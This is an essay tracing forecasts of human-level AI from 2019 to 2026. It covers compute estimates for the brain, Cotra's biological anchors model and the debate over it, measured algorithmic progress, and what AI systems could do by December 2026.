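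Kapor and Kurzweil had argued in 2002 about whether machines could learn from reading, and GPT-2 was an early test of that idea. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil had warned that if engineers trained a single large network on all the complexities of language, "the results will be limited at best", and he recommended separate parts for different levels of meaning. GPT-2 was a single network, yet it wrote better than earlier systems assembled from separate parts.

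DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players manage an economy and an army and can't see most of the map. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against many versions of itself. It was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Each version trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips. DeepMind needed a separate network for each of the game's three sides, and none of them could play anything else.

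Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, whereas earlier programs had mastered only the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it worked out its basic strategy in eight days by playing against itself on a single server, and they estimate that renting the same computing would cost about $144. The advance therefore owed more to a better method than to faster hardware.

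Physical skills were further behind. Most people can turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube without practice, but the network in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) learned to do it after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program decided which turns to make. The hand solved moderately scrambled cubes in 60 percent of attempts and the hardest ones in 20 percent.

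None of these systems could have done an office job. GPT-2 could draft a letter but might get the facts wrong, and it could not learn to use a new program or retain information from one day to the next.

### Two readings of the year

On one reading, 2019 showed that software was the obstacle. Summit was faster than Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's speed and about six times faster than Kurzweil's estimate, but nobody had a program that would make it intelligent. Lanier and McCarthy would have expected this.

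The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. Summit had been running for little more than a year, and its operators used it mostly for science other than AI. Moravec had argued that researchers find good programs by trial and error on fast machines, and hardly any AI researcher had used a machine of that speed for long. The hardware that thousands of them could afford to experiment on was still 30 to 100 times too slow by Kurzweil's estimate. Kurzweil had also expected the software to take another ten years, so its absence in 2019 counts against OpenCog's developers, who had expected it by about 2019, but not against his date of 2029.

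Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn from reward, drew a different lesson from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019, he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning, in which it improves from data or practice. Both keep getting better as computing becomes cheaper. He described a pattern:

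1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps at first and is satisfying to them.
3. Progress then levels off.
4. A simpler method that uses far more computing overtakes the program.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. McCarthy had complained that Deep Blue won by raw speed and taught researchers little about intelligence, while Sutton saw its victory as typical of how AI advances. McCarthy had also pointed out that brute force failed in Go, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining search with neural networks trained partly on games it played against itself.

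Kurzweil had suggested something similar for chess in his 1999 book. His program would search ahead and judge the positions it reached with a neural network trained on a century of master games. He proposed this to Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team, who liked it, but IBM ended its chess project. The basic idea therefore existed about seventeen years before AlphaGo. Researchers also improved the methods for training large networks in those years, so faster chips were not the only cause of the progress. Still, this history fits Sutton's account better than the view that AI lacked only a new idea.

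Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people had put a great deal of ingenuity into the systems Sutton admired. Networks that recognise images, for example, work well because their designers built them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing. Sutton had assumed that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, but graphics card prices support Brooks. Laboratories could still get more computing by spending more, as the leading ones were doing. Amodei and Hernandez had calculated in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, many times faster than prices fell.

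Pluribus fits poorly with a simple version of Sutton's argument because it needed so little computing. But it relied on search and learning, and its designers gave it no examples of human play. Sutton did not deny that researchers have to invent such methods, and he advised them to prefer software methods that improve with more computing.

His essay also leaves open how much computing human-level AI would need. The brain estimates alone aren't enough to settle this, because they cover only the computing needed to run a finished mind. GPT-2 needed only about 3 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produced, so an ordinary graphics card could run it easily. OpenAI had used most of its computing to train the model, and the forecasts for 2019 had left training out.

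## 2020 to 2021: the computing power needed for training

Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished AI system needs to do its work. Training compute is the total number of operations its developers use to train it. Kurzweil and Bostrom both expected machines to learn, but they forecast only running compute.

Training a neural network can take far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

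### Thirty years of a brain

Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. A supercomputer running at 10¹⁷ operations per second, the speed Bostrom forecast, would need ten million seconds, or about four months, to perform as many. Graphics cards bought for $1,000 in 2019 would need nearly a thousand years.

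Kurzweil had said that a machine could get a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days. To fit twenty years into three weeks, it would have to run about 350 times as fast as a brain. The $4,000 computer he forecast for 2019 would only have matched a brain's speed, so it would have finished its education in 2039. A laboratory could have linked 350 of them for $1.4 million and copied the result to other machines. Leaving training out of the forecast would have been a small mistake if machines learned as much from each operation as people do.

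In the 1980s and 1990s, forecasters had little reason to expect training to need so much computing power. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that a programmer of Moravec's day wrote a chess program, adjusted it a little and ran it. Researchers could train neural networks only a few layers deep, and making them wider helped little. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 models. Its designers had no standard way to improve a single model's predictions by using much more computing power.

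By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with about 10²³ operations, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ to train PaLM, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. GPT-3's training therefore used about a tenth of the lifetime total, and PaLM's used about two and a half times that total.

Neither model was human-level, so a childhood's worth of computing was not enough with the training methods of 2022. But developers may still have needed more computing. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second instead of 10¹⁵, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ operations, forty times what PaLM's training used. A newborn's brain also has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and a lifetime total doesn't include that search.

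### Carlsmith's review of the brain estimates

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does:

| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Count the signals between brain cells and the computing needed to model them | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
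| Scale up from the retina, using Moravec's figure for it | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from the retina, using recent neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual part of the cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Calculate the most that an ideal computer could do with the brain's energy | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Compare how fast brains and computers move information around | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

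The three rows that scale up from part of the brain are versions of one method. Carlsmith gave most weight to counting signals. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he started with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumed that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arriving at synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which produces the range in the table. He thought slower processes, such as chemicals that spread through the brain and affect many cells at once, would add little.

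His firing rates are much lower than those in the older estimates. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse, and Kurzweil 200. With one signal a second, Bostrom's estimate falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

Carlsmith was less persuaded by estimates based on the retina. Moravec had assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, adjusts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith began with a network that classifies images using about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ operations per second at ten images a second. He then made what he called "very made-up" guesses about how much of the cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to see as well as a person.

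The energy calculation uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase per second. The brain may work in ways that erase few bits, so the computing needed to replace it could exceed this limit.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. He did not try to estimate the minimum, and a system designed more efficiently than the brain might need fewer.

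If 10¹⁵ is right, Kurzweil's forecast for affordable hardware was much more accurate than his own brain estimate implied. The computer he priced at $4,000 was 1.5 to 5 times too slow in 2019, instead of 30 to 100 times. A shortage of computing power to run AI is therefore less likely to have held it back.

Carlsmith warned that all these numbers were rough, because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain processes information. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. He also cited an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who studied a simulated computer chip with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Although they could observe and change anything in the chip, the methods did not show how it processed information.

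### From a lifetime to all of evolution

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a model to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition depends on an AI's effects, a system might meet it without being able to do everything a person can. Cotra released the model in 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its numbers were still in flux.

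Cotra first asked how much training such a system would need with the methods of 2020. She based her answers on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The table gives the median and weight that Epoch AI report for each:

| Anchor | Training compute, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
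| Network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

Cotra set the lifetime anchor at ten thousand times the 10²⁴ worked out above because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. Without this adjustment, the anchor would have implied that a system trained with as much computing as AlphaStar had a substantial chance of being transformative, even though AlphaStar could only play StarCraft II. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a tiny worm.

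The three brain-sized networks received most of the weight. Their training compute is

operations per second of experience × seconds in the horizon × number of examples

A second of experience is the amount of material a person takes in during one second, or three or four words for a reader. The horizon is how much experience a system needs before its developers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A system that predicts the next word can be scored almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months for each result, and every example would then take millions of times as much computing power. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about thirty years, and regarded the horizon as the model's largest uncertainty.

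Even her lowest median is 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-3. If she was right, nobody in 2019 could have trained a transformative system by this route, even with a computer fast enough to run one. Carlsmith pointed out that training turns computing power and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. On that view, the software for human-level AI was missing in 2019 partly because of a shortage of computing power, and that shortage was much larger than Kurzweil and Bostrom had estimated.

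Cotra then estimated how quickly the necessary training would become affordable. She assumed that:

- better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit;
- the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the output of the largest economy.

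Together, the three trends multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.5 each year. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025. Her model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and a 78 percent chance by 2100. She rounded the median date to 2050.

### How Cotra's numbers held up

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls giving transformative AI about a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Within two years, she had raised the chance to 35 percent and moved the median to 2040 because AI had improved surprisingly fast, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and she thought training with short horizons might be enough.

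By 2026 Alexander could compare Cotra's inputs with what had happened. She had come close on spending and on the price of computing, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. She expected methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient each year. She had also left out that developers would train their largest models for longer. The computing they used grew 3.6-fold a year, and better methods brought the total improvement to 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander says Cotra had expected.

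The difference in growth rates compounds. If the largest training run started at GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020, it would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than either date because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to larger anchors.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the forecast moved to 2030.

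Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. Alexander attributes the error to methods improving faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have easy improvements to find, than on old tests like the one in the study.

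The choice of anchor mattered much less. Alexander thought the most plausible was a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and found that removing all the others barely changed the result. He ruled out horizons of seconds because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were still not human-level. This argument is doubtful because Cotra's horizon concerns how quickly a system gets feedback in training, and systems trained on short examples may learn to do long tasks. But his main finding also holds for Kurzweil's forecast, in which the growth rate mattered far more than the brain estimate. Kurzweil overestimated growth and his date came too early, while Cotra underestimated it and her date now looks too late.

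### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked Cotra's model in December 2021, well before anyone could check its inputs this way. He wrote most of his essay as imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, and added a real exchange he had with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. He argued that all these forecasters had made the same mistake. The arrival of human-level AI, he wrote, depends on three things:

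1. how much computing is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph;
2. how much people know about building AI, which they can't;
3. how much computing human-level AI requires at each level of knowledge, about which they know almost nothing.

The computing power needed for human-level AI falls as people learn more about how to build it. AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets this falling requirement, so a forecaster who knows only the supply can't predict the date. Yudkowsky thought the brain was a poor guide to the requirement. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI had to wait until engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he expected them to use computing power just as differently.

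Yudkowsky considered Cotra's allowance for better methods far too simple. At her rate, methods would have become about fifty times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and fifty times as much computing. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. He expected developers to reach human-level AI by some route that needed less computing and that Cotra had not imagined, and complained that adding more anchors only made a bad forecasting method look careful.

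Yudkowsky also cited a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report had done with its forecast of 2050. In 1999, at nineteen, Yudkowsky himself had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. He now thought "I don't know" would have been the right answer at the time.

Yudkowsky's account of Moravec is unfair, though. His essay says Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when a supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1980s he had predicted 2020 or 2030, when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough. Neither 2030 nor Kurzweil's date of 2029 had arrived when Yudkowsky wrote, so he could show that the reasoning was weak, but not yet that all the dates were wrong.

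### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the model's purpose, which he had already explained in an essay titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes Cotra's own caveats. Cotra argued that training one gigantic network is a wasteful way to build AI. If it would work at all, somebody will probably have done it or found something cheaper by the time a developer can afford it. The model's date is therefore a rough upper limit, and a new method would only make it earlier. Cotra had added that the model probably gave too high a chance for the next few years, when data or regulation might cause delays, and too low a chance for the distant future.

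Yudkowsky answered that the wasteful method might not work. He suspected that if developers enlarged the GPT design to the size of a brain, its progress would stall not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one would expect of a GPT-4. This part of his case has held up worst. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that larger training runs had kept bringing fairly predictable gains, and that AI systems were close to doing tasks that take a person a day. Developers had also begun to let models use more computing while working on an answer, but Alexander did not count this as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had expected.

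Karnofsky replied to the 20-watt analogy that he would take an energy forecast seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more energy, and if no better measure existed. Researchers had seen such improvement with computing power. His reply answers the analogy, but it depends on the training methods of the time, and nobody could have plotted the same improvement in 1988. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a forecaster has to know how people will build AI.

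Karnofsky also doubted that past forecasts fit Platt's joke very well. His own median was about 2060, and he knew people who had used Cotra's report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. Moravec's forecast impressed him, even with the early dates that Yudkowsky attributed to it. If human-level AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 is far better than the usual opinion of the time, that it was nowhere in sight. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to take the subject seriously, but too loose for choosing between 2019 and 2040.

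In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader objected that computing might not be the main obstacle. GPT-3 could learn from text that people had already written, the reader argued, but nobody knew what data a machine would need to learn everything else. Another reader answered that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth of that to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to prepare the data. The first reader doubted that this would work for the hardest tasks, and Cotra's model has no separate estimate for obtaining such data.

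Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. His reason was that researchers would find a better method before the existing one succeeded, but by 2026 the existing one was succeeding much sooner than Cotra had expected. He was also right that knowledge of how to build AI was the hardest input to measure. It could still be measured, since Crox moved the forecast from the same kind of model to 2030 using only measured rates of growth. Those measurements came from systems that already worked and were improving, which forecasters in 1999 did not have.

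## 2022 to 2026: whether software or computing power was the obstacle

By 2024 researchers had a rough way to measure progress in AI software. They estimated how much training compute developers needed each year to reach a fixed level of ability, and counted any fall in that amount as an improvement in methods.

### Separating methods from computing

Suppose a developer in 2020 needs 1,000 units of computing to train a model to a certain score, and another developer reaches the same score in 2022 with 250. Methods have become four times as efficient, so if the second developer uses 10,000 units, the model should be as good as one trained with 40,000 units and the methods of 2020. A newsletter article by Epoch AI calls the 40,000 units "effective compute".

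Researchers had made similar comparisons for other programs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review in which Katja Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as faster hardware to progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. Grace thought these figures were optimistic, partly because fast-improving problems attract more attention. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match the best image classifier of 2012 fell 44-fold by 2019. Cotra relied on their study for her estimate of progress in methods.

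Nobody could retrain hundreds of old language models, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted the words in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to many training runs:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

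L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. If a 2022 model predicted better than a 2016 model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, they attributed the difference to better methods. That difference includes the effect of better training text, which they could not separate out with their data.

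Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a corresponding figure of nine months for image classification. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues took their statistical approach from the image study.

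Ho and colleagues' estimate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in computing. Over the same period, the amount of computing developers used grew about a million-fold. Measured in doublings, this growth accounts for nearly 60 percent of the combined gain. When Ho and colleagues instead divided up the fall in prediction error, they attributed between 60 and 95 percent of it to computing.

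Developers usually adopted new methods and bigger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

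If methods improved more slowly, computing would account for an even larger share of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found this pattern, with training compute for the most capable models growing almost 5,000-fold while methods shared across the industry made computing only 7.5 times as effective. Developers' private techniques also mattered, since some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others for the same ability.

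### Gains that appear only at large scale

The figure of 22,000 is also puzzling, because researchers can't easily name enough inventions to explain it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for it by experiment. They took a small transformer, the type of network introduced in 2017 that GPT-2 and its successors use, and removed its later improvements one at a time. Most had made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

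They found most of the missing gain when they trained larger networks. To reach an easy level of prediction, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two trends to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at that scale |
|---|---|
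| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the gain, measured in doublings. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law.

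The rate of progress in AI software depends on which model new ones are compared with. The transformers that developers train gain about 63 percent in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, simply because training runs get bigger, but they remain twice as efficient as an older transformer at any scale.

The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. Researchers also know much less about scaling up LSTMs than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI thinks better training text explains much of the measured progress, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Their finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than their estimate of its size.

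Some improvements help large networks as much as small ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a small addition to the transformer called Canon layers. With these layers, a network of 8 billion adjustable values matched the best final score of an ordinary one with about 30 percent less training text, and the saving did not shrink across three sizes of network. But it would take more than twenty such savings, multiplied together, to equal a 3,360-fold gain.

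### What falling prices measure

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

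It is tempting to read this as the speed of progress in software, but several other things lower the price:

- Chips get cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost nine.
- Profit margins shrink. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up.
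- Investors may pay part of the bill. One of Roodman and Bye's readers asked how much of the fall comes from companies selling at a loss.

The price also covers only running a model. A developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of better methods. They looked at models that anyone may download and run, because competition keeps sellers' markups on these small, and then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that better methods cut the cost of running models by a factor of about three each year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but the newer estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

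Prices fell much more slowly by another measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from more than 21,000 posted prices for models. The index roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and the buyer pays for every word.

### The methods of 2026 on the computers of 2019

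If software was the obstacle, developers in 2019 should have been able to build human-level AI with today's methods. GPT-2 provides a small-scale check. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, estimated that training it in 2019 cost about $43,000, using 32 Google chips for a week. In January 2026 he spent about $73, using eight Nvidia chips for three hours, to train a model that scored slightly better on a set of 22 tests.

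The cost had fallen almost 600-fold. Karpathy used about 220 times fewer chip-hours, but each of his chips was about eight times as fast, so he needed roughly 27 times less computing. The rest of the drop, a factor of about 21, came from cheaper computing. A 27-fold gain in seven years is about 60 percent a year, far below the rate that Ho and colleagues found. One would expect this from Gundlach and colleagues' results, because GPT-2 was small.

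The largest training runs of 2019 used around 10²³ operations. DeepMind trained twelve versions of AlphaStar in parallel, which would have taken nearly 2 × 10²³ operations at the chips' peak speed and perhaps half that in practice. We can estimate what today's methods could have done with 10²³ operations by applying the published rates over the seven years from the end of 2019 to the end of 2026.

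| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain in seven years | 10²³ operations would match the best AI of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's GPT-2 costs | 1.6 times | 27 times | Mid-2021 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 180 times | Early 2022 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 1,000 times | Autumn 2022 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 10 million times | Early 2024 |

The last column also uses the growth of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold a year since 2020. At Ho and colleagues' rate, effective compute has grown about 13-fold a year, so a thousandfold gain equals a little under three years of growth. The gain varies enormously across the rates in the table, but its equivalent in years varies by less than three. Spending a hundred times as much in 2019 would have gained a developer only another one to two years.

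These dates may be too early, judging by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025. Epoch AI points out that it took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3 and did far better on a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI reported that on common tests it performed about as well as o3-mini, a model from January 2025. It uses only about twice as many operations per word as GPT-2, so a good graphics card from 2019 is fast enough to run it.

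But knowing how to train gpt-oss-20b would not have been enough to do it in 2019. Developers often train small models on text that bigger models have written. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. In 2019 there was no strong model to learn from, and training one would have taken far more computing power than training the small model.

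The calculation has other weaknesses. Ho and colleagues' rate comes from models built before 2024 and leaves out what developers do after the main training run, such as rewarding a model for correct answers. Epoch AI's figure is meant to include this later work, but Ho gives it a range from 2 to 50 times a year. Over seven years, that range gives a total gain of anywhere from 128-fold to almost a trillion-fold.

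### What AI can do in December 2026

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made news by solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

AI systems also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, which tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take a person about two seconds, while the best model of early 2025 completed about half of those that take an hour.

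Models can also pass for people in short conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled Turing test in which each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of the conversations when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and in 36 percent when they had not. The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil requires two-hour interviews and is still open. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identify AI-generated images from recent models 54 percent of the time, close to chance.

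AI is weaker at work that nobody can check quickly. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its office, and none met its standard for employees. A month earlier, it had concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research and development. In a note on Anthropic's figures for automation, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that many companies now let AI write nearly all their code, but that they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear.

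### Whether human-level AI exists

Some researchers think human-level AI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, because they could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks, including ones their developers had not planned for. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar case in the journal Nature. They argued that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no individual person has either.

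Others set a higher standard. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubted that models were close to learning as people do. He noted that companies were paying to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. A machine that could learn on the job, as a new office worker has to, would not need separate training for every program. Epoch AI's test suggests that this objection still partly applied a year later.

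Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with those who want to protect existing institutions from change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would look for ways to make the trials faster and more efficient.

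Slow adoption is not evidence about what AI can do, because a machine might be able to do a job for years before anyone used it. But Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan acknowledges that AI may soon overcome these limitations.

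The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence. He believes that it would take many more technical innovations and that larger language models "won't be nearly enough". Newport is applying Lanier's objection from 2000 to a more advanced form of AI. Like Lanier, he has no method for counting the missing ideas, and someone could accept everything he writes and still think that human-level AI exists.

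Whether it does depends largely on the definition:

| Definition | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Passes a five-minute Turing test | Yes |
| Passes under Kapor and Kurzweil's rules | Undecided, with three years left |
| Has human-level skill in a wide range of subjects, with some gaps | Yes |
| Carries out most professions at least as well as a typical person | No |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than people | No |

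The definition about professions, which Müller and Bostrom used in their survey, comes closest to covering the full range of intellectual work. By that standard, AI is superhuman at some of the hardest parts of the work but still unreliable at some ordinary ones. Few of the forecasters who wrote about 2019 expected such an uneven result.

### Software, computing power, or both

Better methods alone would probably not have produced human-level AI in 2019. People who blame software can point out that the machines of 2019 were fast enough to run gpt-oss-20b and, counting operations alone, to train it. A developer in 2019 with today's knowledge could have built something far better than GPT-2. But by the estimates above, that system would still have been several years behind the AI of 2026, which does not yet meet the standard for most professions.

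More computing power alone would not have done so either. The largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since GPT-3, from 10²³ operations to around 10²⁷. If developers had used 10²⁷ operations to train the LSTMs of 2012, the result would have been equivalent to using 3 × 10²³ operations with the methods of 2023, based on Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3,360. The true result would be worse, because the gap between the older and newer methods widens with scale.

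McCarthy's claim that 1970s computers were fast enough looks much weaker for machines that learn. A PDP-10 would have needed about three billion years to carry out 10²³ operations. Even with methods ten million times as efficient, it would have needed three centuries.

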